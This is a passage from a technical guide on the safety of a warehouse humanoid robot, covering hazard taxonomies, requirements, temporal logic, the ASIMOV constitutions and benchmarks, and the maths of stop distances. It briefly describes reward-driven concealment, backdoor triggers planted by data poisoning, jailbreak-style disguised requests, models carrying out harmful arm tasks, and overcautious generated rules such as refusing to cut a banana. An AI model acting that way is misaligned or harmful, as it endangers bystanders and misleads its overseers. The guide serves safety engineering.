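Contextual hazards depend on the situation as well as on the robot's physical state. Sinha and colleagues place them on a spectrum from physical to semantic safety. Towards the semantic end, recognising the danger takes more knowledge of what things are for, and more time passes between the mistake and the harm. The handover analysis covered only a few seconds. Over a longer period, there is another hazard if the robot returns the cutter to a tote with the blade out and somebody reaches in an hour later without looking.

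Misalignment means the robot acts against what people want even though the request was innocent. The robot's movements may not match its reasoning, for example when it announces that it will turn the handle round and then does not, while the worker is already reaching. Misalignment also includes offensive or threatening gestures, which a robot arm could easily make by waving a knife, and deception, such as a cleaning robot sweeping rubbish under the rug. A warehouse robot whose training rewarded finished tasks might push a dropped cutter under a pallet even without any intention to deceive.

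Adversarial actors are people who misuse the robot or attack it. A bored colleague might tell the robot that the cutter is a plastic prop. Sinha and colleagues also describe backdoors, which few handover analyses would include. In a backdoor, poisoned training data cause a model to stop acting cautiously when it is given a phrase such as "for testing only".

The categories overlap, and Sinha and colleagues did not test whether their list finds hazards that other methods miss. The list added several hazards to the analysis above, but that example is invented and so is weak evidence. Going through the list takes an afternoon, which seems worthwhile.

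### Turning hazards into requirements

Suppose the team first writes, "The robot shall hand over objects safely." The testers run 50 handovers with mugs, tape rolls and closed scissors. Nobody gets hurt, so one tester passes the robot. Another watches the recordings and fails it because it handed over the scissors point first. They can't use the requirement to settle their disagreement because it doesn't specify how to orient objects or which objects to test. It also sets no minimum number of completed handovers, so a robot that declined all 50 requests would pass.

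The obvious fix, "offer tools handle first", gives testers something to check, but it requires the robot to grip the blade. Many box cutters have blades scored to snap off, so a firm grip may break off a sharp piece, which could fall at the worker's feet even though the robot met the requirement.

A better fix is to avoid the hand-to-hand transfer. The robot puts the closed cutter on the bench and steps back, and the worker picks it up. This addresses most of the unsafe commands in the table, including the case where the worker pulls against the gripper. It is slower, and some customers will dislike it.

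For each requirement, the team needs to state when it applies, what the robot must or must not do, a measurable limit, what to do if the robot cannot comply, how bad the harm could be, and how to test the requirement. The three examples below use invented figures.

| | Physical | Semantic | Predictable to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The robot stands at a bench and a person is within 1 m of either hand | Someone asks for an object that can cut, pierce, burn or poison, or that the robot cannot identify | The robot is about to walk off or turn, and a person is within 3 m |
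| Required or forbidden behaviour | Slow both hands | Never release the object into a hand; put it on the bench, closed, and step back | Show the direction of travel first, then keep to it |
| Measurable limit | At most 0.25 m/s, reached within 0.3 s and held for at least 0.5 s | No hand within 0.5 m when the gripper opens; no exposed edge | Signal at least 1 s before the first step; stray at most 0.3 m from the path shown |
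| Fallback | Hold the arms still and keep balancing | Leave the object where it is, or put it down out of reach, and call the supervisor | Stand still until the person has passed |
| Severity | Bruise or crushed finger | Deep cut, burn or poisoning, possibly irreversible | Collision or fall |
| Test | A dummy hand approaches from several sides while outside cameras measure speed | Dangerous objects and harmless look-alikes, several wordings, poor light | People new to the robot watch the signal and point to where it will go |

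How many trials each test needs is a statistical matter for the section on testing the whole robot.

The physical requirement applies only to a standing robot because a walking one would have to slow from its walking speed of 1.5 m/s to 0.25 m/s in 0.3 s, which means braking at about 4 m/s². A 130 kg biped that brakes that hard might fall on the person it was slowing down to protect. Walking needs its own requirement, with a longer distance and gentler braking.

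The semantic requirement also covers objects the robot cannot identify, so that not knowing what a bottle contains leads to the cautious behaviour.

Sinha and colleagues take two properties of motion that matter to bystanders from research on human-robot interaction. Motion is legible if an observer can work out the robot's intention early, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the intention expects. The two can conflict. For example, when an arm reaches for the left of two totes, swinging out to the left at once is more legible, but taking the direct route is more predictable. Staff walking past do not know the robot's current task, so legibility probably matters more in an aisle. Someone who works beside the robot all day may prefer the direct route. Sinha and colleagues note that developers train most robot models for task performance, so nobody should expect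 either property to appear without deliberate effort.

Boston Dynamics, the maker of the humanoid Atlas, starts from the broad principles of predictability, prudence and readiness. Principles like these are too broad to test, so they still need to be turned into requirements that a robot can pass or fail. On a plain reading, predictability leads to the last column of the table and prudence to leaving unidentified objects alone. Readiness would mean that the robot can carry out its fallback at any moment, which it can't do if it has already stretched too far to keep its balance.

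### Rules, formulas and constitutions

The requirements in the table are explicit rules. A site manager can read them, and a program can check any whose terms are measurable. But because they are written in ordinary sentences, they can contain ambiguities that are easy to miss, particularly about time.

Temporal logic removes many of those ambiguities by turning a sentence into a formula about what must hold and when. In signal temporal logic, a version for continuous measurements, G means "always" and F means "eventually", and the brackets after them give a time window in seconds. Let d be the distance in metres from the nearest person to the robot's hands, v the speed of the faster hand and T the length of the task. A first translation of "when a person comes within 1 m, slow the hands to 0.25 m/s within 0.3 s" would be:

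`G[0,T] ( d < 1 ⇒ F[0,0.3] ( v ≤ 0.25 ) )`

This is wrong in an instructive way. "Eventually" requires only one slow moment in each window, so hands that slowed briefly every 0.3 s and rushed in between would comply. The sentence left out that the hands must stay slow. Adding a second "always" repairs it:

`G[0,T] ( d < 1 ⇒ F[0,0.3] G[0,0.5] ( v ≤ 0.25 ) )`

Now the hands must become slow within 0.3 s and stay slow for at least 0.5 s. Because the rule applies again at every instant, the hands cannot speed up while the person is still there. This is why the requirement in the table includes the half second.

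A formula also gives a margin. With a person 0.8 m away, robot hands that settle at 0.20 m/s satisfy the formula by 0.05 m/s, and hands that settle at 0.31 m/s violate it by 0.06 m/s. A tester can therefore identify a robot that only narrowly passes every trial.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates each instruction into such a formula, and a conventional planner and controller then follow it. In 49 simulated tasks with added constraints, such as regions to avoid, a required order of steps, or a waiting time, the system finished the task without breaking a constraint in 80% of cases. SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, did so in 14%. The more informative comparison is with a version of the same system that used a numerical cost in place of the formula, which succeeded in 20%. However, the simulator supplied the exact position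 of every object, which a real warehouse will not. On a real robot arm, the formulas still improved results in all four kinds of task, by up to 45 percentage points.

Writing the formula does not ensure that the robot's behaviour satisfies it. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes one attempt to impose formulas on an existing model without retraining it. The section on constraining the policy covers this subject.

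For behavioural safety, the more serious limit is vocabulary. Torshizi and colleagues' system builds its formulas from a fixed library of measurable conditions, such as whether the gripper has grasped an object. An engineer can add a condition that isn't a measurement, such as "can poison someone", as a yes-or-no input, but another component must then recognise poison, and the logic does not make that component any more accurate.

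A natural-language constitution, by contrast, is a list of rules in ordinary sentences that developers put into the model's prompt and leave the model to interpret. A rule such as "Do not hand anyone a dangerous object" needs no list of objects, but its effect depends on how the model interprets it. For the warehouse robot, formulas suit speeds, distances and timing, while explicit rules suit the closed list of tasks. A constitution is most useful for requests that nobody foresaw, as long as it is not the only safeguard against severe harm.

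### How Google DeepMind generated robot constitutions

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules. They started with harmless images from videos that robots and people wearing head cameras had recorded during everyday tasks. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the image to include it. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the edited image, along with instructions that would have good, neutral and bad outcomes, and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

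This produces far more rules than anyone can use. One way to shorten the list is to add a rule to the constitution only if the existing rules do not cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. To improve a rule, a model generates a situation in which following it would be wrong, amends the rule, and repeats. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

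The same process generated questions for a benchmark called ASIMOV. Sermanet and colleagues added scenarios based on 338,265 injury cases from American hospitals in 2023, along with ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The collection has about 2.9 million instructions, most of them for training. The validation set has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 items in it. A model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with the human labels.

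The best of the 339 constitutions compared on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84.3%, the average of 87.7% on a normal test and 80.9% on an adversarial one. In the adversarial test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution. With no constitution, the model scored 83.6% on the normal test and 33.6% on the adversarial test.

In the normal test, the best constitution raised the score by about four points, but the comparison is uneven. The model with a constitution was asked whether an instruction broke the rules, while the model without one was asked whether it was undesirable, a vaguer question. With the three-word constitution "Do no harm", the model scored 86.3% in the same test. Most of the normal score seems to come from the model's own judgement, and detailed rules help mainly when that judgement has been corrupted.

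The best constitution is also too long for a shift supervisor to check, at about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters scored 82.3%, a much better trade-off between length and performance. Some rules were also too restrictive. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Another generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit any constitution before using it, and they present theirs as research material that is not ready for deployment.

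### Later versions of ASIMOV and what current models score

Asking a model to agree that an instruction is undesirable is a fairly easy test. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder one, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical constraint. Under one constraint, each arm can carry 10 kg, heavier objects need both arms, and anything above 20 kg is too heavy. The model must point to the objects in the image that it may lift.

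In September 2025, the three leading models correctly named the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74%. On the image task, models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. On the video task, models had to name the last moment when a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 s on average, long enough for the warehouse robot to walk more than a metre.

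Those models are now out of date, and the weak scores may have been fairly easy to improve. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 more examples and got a lower violation rate than any of the major models. In July 2026, Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported that Google's new planning model for robots beat its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model can also halt a humanoid when someone approaches, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that such stopping is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

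The same release included ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner that directs a separate movement model. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. This is closer to what the requirements above need, because their fallbacks depend on the robot noticing that it cannot comply.

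ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November 2026, testing models with unsafe requests disguised as acceptable ones. Press accounts give different scores. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of attempts, against 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which cites Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% and puts the number of prompts at 1,500. Both accounts show a large improvement within four months. However, an attacker needs only one disguised request to get through, and Argon's scores imply that between 8 and 18 of the 1,500 would.

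Tests on physical robot arms are much less reassuring. In its RoboHarm test in September 2026, the company Robocurve asked three models to carry out five dangerous tasks, 20 times each: stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, heating a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a power bank into a pot of water, and mixing containers labelled bleach and ammonia. Robocurve gave the instructions directly, without tricks. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab the doll but none of the other 80 requests, and GPT-6 Astra refused two of its 100. The two models attempted 158 of the 160 trials that did not involve the doll.

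The pattern fits the distinction between physical and semantic hazards. "Stab" sounds violent, but recognising the danger in "put the screwdriver in the toaster" requires knowing about toasters. However, the doll was also the only human-like target, so the test cannot separate the word's effect from the doll's. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that Robocurve used a single wording for each task. A product with its own safety checks might do better than these models.

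Even so, a model with a good benchmark score could probably still put a screwdriver into a toaster. Asking a model "is this instruction undesirable?" prompts it to look for danger in a way that telling it to move an arm does not. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the related argument in *EmbodiSafety* that rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands hazards and decides safely. Their alternative has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a longer sequence. For the warehouse robot, a good ASIMOV score is a reason to shortlist a model, but it cannot replace the tests in the requirements table.

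### The hazards that nobody can list

All of this work assumes that someone can write down what the robot should avoid. Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list the long tail of common-sense constraints, such as not giving a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. Sermanet and colleagues, who generated hundreds of rules, accept that a constitution will always have corner cases. If they are right, a robot can meet every written requirement and still hurt someone in a way that seems obvious in hindsight.

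The usual reply is that the list does not have to be complete if the robot also has a general duty to stop or ask when it is unsure. For example, a robot that asks about every unlabelled bottle does not need a rule about solvent. The robot can detect several signs of trouble without understanding the particular danger: a blurred image, an unfamiliar object, a task that is not on its task list, or conflicting orders from two people.

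Current models do not seem to have this habit by default. In Robocurve tests described in Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, robots crossed the accepted risk threshold in 27% of cases, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images. A robot should do less when it can hardly see, so the maker has to write this duty down as a requirement with its own condition and limit, for example that the robot stops handling objects when image sharpness falls below a set value.

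The robot also needs a component that can carry out the duty. MolmoAct2, the third model in RoboHarm, has no language-based way to refuse, so it never refused. A policy that outputs only movements cannot ask a question, so another component has to ask it.

Stopping can cause harm too, as the knife in the aisle showed. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot still has obligations after it abandons a task. For example, a robot carrying a hot drink has to secure it before doing anything else. They also want a restriction to stay in force until there is evidence, beyond an entry in the task log, that it is no longer needed. By that standard, the robot should treat a cutter as open until a camera image shows the blade retracted, even if the log records that someone closed it.

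The work of answering robots' questions grows with the fleet. A robot that moves 40 totes an hour and asks about 1% of them would ask eight questions in a 20-hour day, which is a manageable number. A hundred such robots would ask 800, or one every 90 seconds, and a supervisor answering at that rate will soon start approving requests without reading them. Sinha and colleagues also worry about overwhelming operators. This risk limits how cautious the thresholds for asking can be.

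The reply covers only cases in which the robot has some reason to doubt. In the lamp example, the picture may be sharp, the objects familiar and the task ordinary. If the robot sees that the cord might pass through the handle, it can look from another angle or ask the owner. If it doesn't consider the cord, it has no reason to do either. Nobody has measured how many real hazards are of this kind. For these hazards, the maker has to limit the harm in ways that don't depend on the robot recognising the danger, such as closed totes, a locked drawer for blades, and arms that slow down near people whatever they are holding.

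## Designing protective functions that do not rely on the learned policy

Closed totes, locked blade drawers, and arms that slow down near people all work whether or not the learned policy interprets the scene correctly, but they are not equally dependable. A closed tote protects people as long as the lid holds. Slowing the arms requires a sensor, a computer and the motor drives to work at the moment someone reaches in. A sign that asks staff to keep clear works only if everyone who walks past reads and obeys it.

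ISO 12100 and the Machinery Regulation put risk reduction measures in the same order: inherently safer design, then guards and protective functions, then warnings, training and manuals. The last measures are usually the cheapest, so without this order a maker could put a warning label on a gripper that crushes fingers and never consider a weaker motor.

### Lower mass, compliant joints and force limits

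Some robots may touch people while moving, provided that the contact is gentle enough. Engineers call this power and force limiting. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a limit on the energy transferred to the body becomes a limit on speed:

`v_max = F_max / √(k · μ)`, where `μ = m_r · m_h / (m_r + m_h)`

F_max is the highest acceptable force on the body part that the robot hits, and k is the stiffness of that part. m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the share of each one's mass that takes part in the collision.

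Suppose a chest tolerates 280 N and has a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg may hit it at up to 0.84 m/s, and an arm with half that effective mass at up to 1.15 m/s. If the whole 130 kg warehouse robot walks into the person, the limit is 0.32 m/s, about a fifth of its top speed. Halving the robot's weight raises that limit only to 0.36 m/s, because the person is lighter than the robot in both cases and gets pushed away.

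Light arms are therefore worth paying for. A lighter body does little to make collisions at walking pace safer, but it halves the energy of a fall. It also requires smaller batteries and weaker motors, so the robot works shorter shifts and carries lighter totes.

A compliant joint has a spring, or a motor controlled to act like one, between the drive and the limb. In a collision, the limb gives way before the inertia of the motor and gearbox reaches the person. But the arm sags under load and tends to oscillate, so it places totes more slowly and less precisely.

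Force limits restrict what the robot can do even more directly. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition limits Class I robots to a moving mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 0.25 m/s. Their safety functions need only performance level (PL) b, while those of all other robots need PL d. A 15 kg tote weighs 147 N, so a robot that lifts it with two hands exceeds 50 N with each and falls outside Class I.

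The contact limits also depend on whether the person can move away. The standard distinguishes between a blow, where the body can recoil, and clamping, where someone is caught between the robot and a shelf, for example, and the force continues. It gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and the company that installs the robot has to measure the actual contact. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be collaborative. The box-cutter accident shows why the whole application matters, because the arm stayed well within its force limit.

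### Setting and reaching a Performance Level

If a risk remains after design, the maker adds a protective function. According to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, the function's specification must include a title, the event that triggers it, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, and the required performance level (PL). For the warehouse robot, the title could be "stop walking near people". The trigger is a laser scanner detecting anything within a set distance, and the reaction is to stop walking and stay balanced. None of this involves the learned policy, which cannot delay the reaction.

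The required PL depends on the answers to the three questions in the first section, about injury, exposure and escape. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* lists the codes for these answers: S1 (slight) or S2 (serious) for injury, F1 (seldom) or F2 (frequent) for exposure, and P1 (avoidable under some conditions) or P2 (hardly avoidable) for escape. A chart in ISO 13849-1 gives the required PL for each combination of codes. The codes for the warehouse robot might look like this:

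| Safety function | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the padded hands near people | S1, bruise | F2, all day | P1, the person can pull away | b |
| Hold the arms up when the power fails | S2, broken hand | F1, rare | P2, no warning | d |
| Stop walking near people who are standing | S2, crushing or a fall | F2, all day | P1, room to step aside | d |
| Stop walking near people who are kneeling | S2, crushing or a fall | F2, all day | P2, cannot get up in time | e |

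The last two rows describe the same stop, so the kneeling worker raises the requirement for the whole function to PL e. Moving the labels to waist height, which the section on permitted uses suggested for another reason, might bring the requirement back to PL d and avoid an expensive change to the robot.

The answers involve judgement, and ISO 13849-1 does not specify which safety functions or performance levels (PL) a particular application needs (ISO, 2023). The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 filled this gap with a general requirement for PL d. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the new edition sets a level for each function according to the risk. A maker of walking robots can use those levels as a starting point but has to justify them itself.

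To reach the required performance level (PL), the designer can buy better parts, duplicate them, or have the system test itself. The robot works 146,000 hours over its 20-year life. Suppose a single stop circuit fails dangerously four times in a million hours, or about once in 34 years at that rate of use. The dangerous failure rates below come from a simplified calculation and are graded by the bands that IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists for each PL.

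| Stop circuit | Dangerous failures per hour | PL |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4 in a million | b |
| Two channels, no self-test | 1.3 in a million | c |
| Two channels, self-test finds 90% of faults | 0.23 in a million | d |
| The same, but 10% of faults disable both channels | about 0.6 in a million | d |

A second channel helps less without a self-test, because if the first channel fails unnoticed, the robot may work for years on the other one. A self-test detects the failure, so the robot stops for repair while it still has a working channel. In the last row, most of the remaining risk comes from faults that disable both channels at once, such as the failure of a shared power supply. A third channel on the same supply would barely reduce that risk.

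ISO 13849-1 uses more careful versions of these quantities. The category describes the architecture, MTTFD is the mean time to a dangerous failure of one channel, diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that self-tests find, and a points score covers common-cause failures. Industrial robots used to need two channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* notes that the new edition drops this requirement if the failure rate is low enough, so a single very reliable channel may be enough.

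A PL covers the whole chain from sensor to motor. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite an emergency-stop reference design from Siemens, their employer. The button and input circuit, safety controller and two power switches together fail dangerously about seven times in a billion hours, which is well within PL e. This total is the sum of the three parts' failure rates, so a reliable controller cannot offset a high failure rate in the switches.

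PL d limits how often the stop fails when someone needs it, not how often the robot does something harmful, so the box-cutter accident would not count as such a failure. The PL also does not show that the stop is adequate. If an engineer sets the scanner to trigger at 1 m and the robot needs 2 m to stop, the robot can still hit someone even when the function works as designed. A supplier's statement that a robot "has PL d" is therefore incomplete unless the supplier also names the function and the conditions under which it protects people.

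### Stop categories and the robot that falls when it stops

Machine builders distinguish three ways to stop, which the electrical standard EN 60204-1 defines:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on.

For a bolted-down arm with good brakes, category 0 is the simplest and most dependable choice, since a machine without power cannot start moving again. A biped needs power to stay upright, so a category 0 stop can make it fall. The first section estimated the energy of a fall at about 1,000 J, for a drop of 0.8 m. If the robot falls from fully upright to flat on the floor, its centre of mass drops about 0.9 m, which releases about 1,150 J (130 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m). That is nearly eight times its kinetic energy at top walking speed. If it falls stiffly,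 like a post, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s.

Category 1 solves the problem only if the robot reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling, before the power goes off. Category 2 lets the robot remain standing, but the protective stop then relies on the balance controller throughout.

Ding and colleagues call this dependence on active balance the fail-passive gap. To find out where certification fails, they built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, using ordinary safety components. A light curtain guards the open side, a safety controller evaluates its signal, and a wireless link carries the stop command to the robot. Engineers can calculate failure rates for the curtain and the controller by established methods, but nobody has one for the last part of the chain, the robot's own computer and its balancing policy. In the Siemens emergency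 stop, the last part of the chain is a pair of power switches, which are the easiest part to certify.

A designer of bipeds can therefore only partly achieve what this section's title describes. The stop can be independent of the policy that chooses tasks and moves the arms, but it still depends on the controller that keeps the robot upright, which on many humanoids is also a trained network.

How quickly the robot can safely stop also depends on when in its stride the stop command arrives. It can brake quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down where it will help the robot balance before it can stop. Braking too hard can also topple the robot, so beyond a certain point, stopping faster is more dangerous. Ding and colleagues measured stops that took 0.3 to 1.0 s.

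They also interrupted communication with the robot in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 s. This is encouraging, and the robot did better than the early Digit that fell when it lost its external controller. But even if one stop in ten ended in a fall, twelve successes in a row would happen more than a quarter of the time.

### How far away people have to be

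A protective stop has to begin early enough to prevent a collision. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot walks towards the person at 1.5 m/s. The system takes 0.2 s to react, and the robot then takes another 0.6 s to stop, slowing at 2.5 m/s².

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.6) = 1.28 m before the robot stands still.
- The robot covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m before it starts to brake.
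- It covers another 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.45 m while braking.

The total is 2.03 m, before any allowance for sensor error. The assumed times are plausible but not cautious. Ding and colleagues' listed delays for sensing, computing and communication add up to about 0.12 s with their measured wireless delay, or 0.27 s if the wireless link takes its full timeout. If the stop signal arrives mid-step and stopping takes 1.0 s instead of 0.6 s, the distance rises to 2.97 m.

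The calculation agrees with the current standards. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the older formula, from ISO/TS 15066. The formula adds the same three distances, an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor reacts, and allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has a separate binding annex on the separation distance, though Hartmann and colleagues note that this part excludes mobile platforms.

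The closest match for a walking robot is ISO 13855:2024, which covers the placement of safeguards on machinery in general. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its version for a moving hazard:

`S = K·T + D_DS + S_M + Z`, where `S_M = v₀·T − (d/2)·t_m² + (a/2)·t_r²`

K is the person's speed, fixed at 1.6 m/s for walking, and T is the total response time, here 0.8 s. D_DS and Z are the allowances for reach and error. S_M is the distance the machine covers, calculated from its starting speed v₀, its deceleration d over the braking time t_m, and its possible acceleration a during the reaction time t_r. If the warehouse robot does not accelerate, S_M is 1.20 − 0.45 = 0.75 m, the same as 0.30 + 0.45 m above. If it can accelerate at 1 m/s² during the reaction time, the last term adds 0.02 m.

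The allowances can matter more than that. If the scanner detects a person's legs while their outstretched arm is 0.85 m further forward, and the measurements can be off by 0.1 m, the distance increases from 2.03 m to 2.98 m. A scanner on a walking robot also sways with every step, which increases the measurement error. Pilz adds that anyone measuring T must use the highest of ten measurements. On a biped, some of those ten stops should be in mid-step, or the highest value will be too low.

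None of these formulas accounts for a fall. ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) excludes gravity falls, people who run or jump, and people under 14. Synapticon's white paper *Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots* proposes adding a term for the fall zone, the area that a toppling robot can hit. Synapticon makes motor drives and sells a safety system built around this idea, and no published standard requires the term. For a robot 1.8 m tall, the term adds at least 1.8 m, which raises the distance from 2.03 m to 3.83 m. A robot that falls with its arms stretched out reaches further.

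It is debatable whether the whole 1.8 m belongs in the sum. Including it means assuming that every stop ends in a fall towards the person, which is very pessimistic. But the sum also leaves out any distance the person walks after the robot has stopped. A fall from upright takes roughly a second, and someone who keeps walking covers another 1.6 m in that time. The decision should depend on how often the robot falls. If a maker could show that falls during a stop are as rare as dangerous failures at PL d, leaving the term out would be reasonable. Nobody can show that yet without a failure rate for the balance controller, so including the term seems the better default.

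### Sitting down, wheels, slower walking and fences

Making the robot walk more slowly near people is the easiest option because it needs no new hardware. The table uses the same reaction time and deceleration as before.

| Robot's speed | Distance without a fall | Distance with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.03 m | 3.83 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.36 m | 3.16 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m | 2.59 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.54 m | 2.34 m |
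| Standing still | 0 m | 1.80 m |

Slowing the robot from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s cuts the required separation distance by more than half if that distance doesn't allow for a fall, but by only a third if it does. The robot's first operating domain allows aisles 2 m wide, where two people pass about 1 m apart. Without allowing for a fall, the robot could walk past a worker there at about 0.7 m/s, but with a fall included, it cannot let anyone past even when it is standing still.

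A seated robot has a lower centre of mass and a shorter reach, and it can switch off its motors without toppling, so sitting down allows a category 1 stop. However, sitting takes longer than stopping, so it works well when someone approaches from a distance but poorly when someone steps out from behind a pallet. It also requires floor space, and the robot has to keep its balance on the way down.

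Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a further step for a robot that has lost its balance and cannot avoid falling, in which the drives damp the joints so that it falls in a guided movement instead of collapsing. This could soften the impact considerably, but a 130 kg robot could still land on someone, and the maker would have to measure the effect on that person.

A wheeled base with a wide footprint stands without power, so the robot can use an ordinary category 0 stop with brakes, and the fall term largely disappears. Wheels alone are not enough, since some wheeled robots balance actively and fall without power. Even a wide base can tip if the robot brakes hard while holding a heavy tote up high. The first release will operate on dry, level floors with no stairs, so the warehouse robot seems to gain little from legs. Makers of legged robots can reply that legs need less floor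 space and that customers will later want robots that can handle stairs and kerbs. But stairs and kerbs matter only for later releases, and the people in the first warehouse would bear the risk in the meantime.

Keeping people out of the robots' work area works with every kind of robot and needs no new technology. Agility Robotics' chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). His objection is strong against one enclosure per robot but weaker against one fence around a hall where only robots work. A site can also reserve some aisles for robots at certain hours. However, fences prevent people and robots from working side by side, which is mostly what buyers of humanoids hope for.

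### Agility's Digit 4 and Digit 5

Agility has tried several of these answers in turn with its humanoid Digit, moving from a remote emergency stop to an onboard safety computer and a category 1 stop, as the first section described. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) adds that this computer provides safety functions that meet PL d. It communicates using Fail Safe over EtherCAT, a protocol for safety signals between a robot's components. A PL d stop triggered by a button or a fault does not protect a person whom the robot has not detected, which is consistent with the barriers around every Digit in the field.

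Agility announced Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. At 129 kg and 1.81 m, it is almost exactly the size of the illustrative robot. According to techAU, an Australian technology site, Digit 5 uses sensors and AI software to look for people, and it can move around them, stop or sit down. It uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close.

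On paper this is a sensible combination. Steering around people keeps the distance large, stopping removes the robot's own speed, and sitting shortens the fall. Because the controller is separate, the software that plans the work does not also decide whether to stop. The combination's weak point is probably detection, which depends on AI and so needs the kind of evidence described in the section on learned components.

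Agility has announced all of this, but nobody has certified it. In September the company expected Digit 5 to carry a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European law, so it did not yet have one. ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. Digit 5 builds on a safety platform from the chip company NVIDIA, which released the core software to registered developers for early access. Several certification bodies recognise NVIDIA's inspection laboratory as part of their process, but this does not certify a robot that uses the platform.

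Claims Journal describes legged humanoids, even with the new design, as less predictable than similar wheeled machines and a bigger safety risk near people. To judge Digit 5, a buyer would need the PL of each response, the distance at which it triggers, the longest measured stopping time, and the number of falls during stops.

### Whether worst-case distances leave the robot any useful work

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, objects that safety systems assume a worst case that rarely occurs, and so keep interrupting safe, productive behaviour. His company sells robot safety systems and would benefit from a change of approach, but the complaint is easy to confirm with numbers.

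Suppose 30 people an hour walk past the warehouse robot, and it stops whenever someone is within 3.83 m. If each person takes about 5 s to cross that zone and the robot takes perhaps another 5 s to restart, it loses five minutes an hour, or 8% of its time, which many customers would accept. But a worker who kneels by a pallet in the zone for ten minutes stops the robot for that whole time. If someone also has to reset the robot by hand after every stop, as in Ding and colleagues' cell, a supervisor who takes two minutes to arrive would need the entire hour for 30 resets. Downtime therefore depends at least as much on how people move and how the robot restarts as on the stopping distance.

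Several groups have tried to recover the lost time without giving up the protection. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the stop zone is a set of spheres around the parts of a robot. The spheres grow as the robot speeds up and shrink as it slows down, and the system recalculates them ten times a second. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions, but less time than with a conventional method that slows the robot according to distance.

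*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a method that tracks where people walk over time, maps the busy areas, and proposes zones that take cycle time and floor space into account. In a warehouse, such a map might show that most robot stops are caused by people taking a single shortcut to the canteen.

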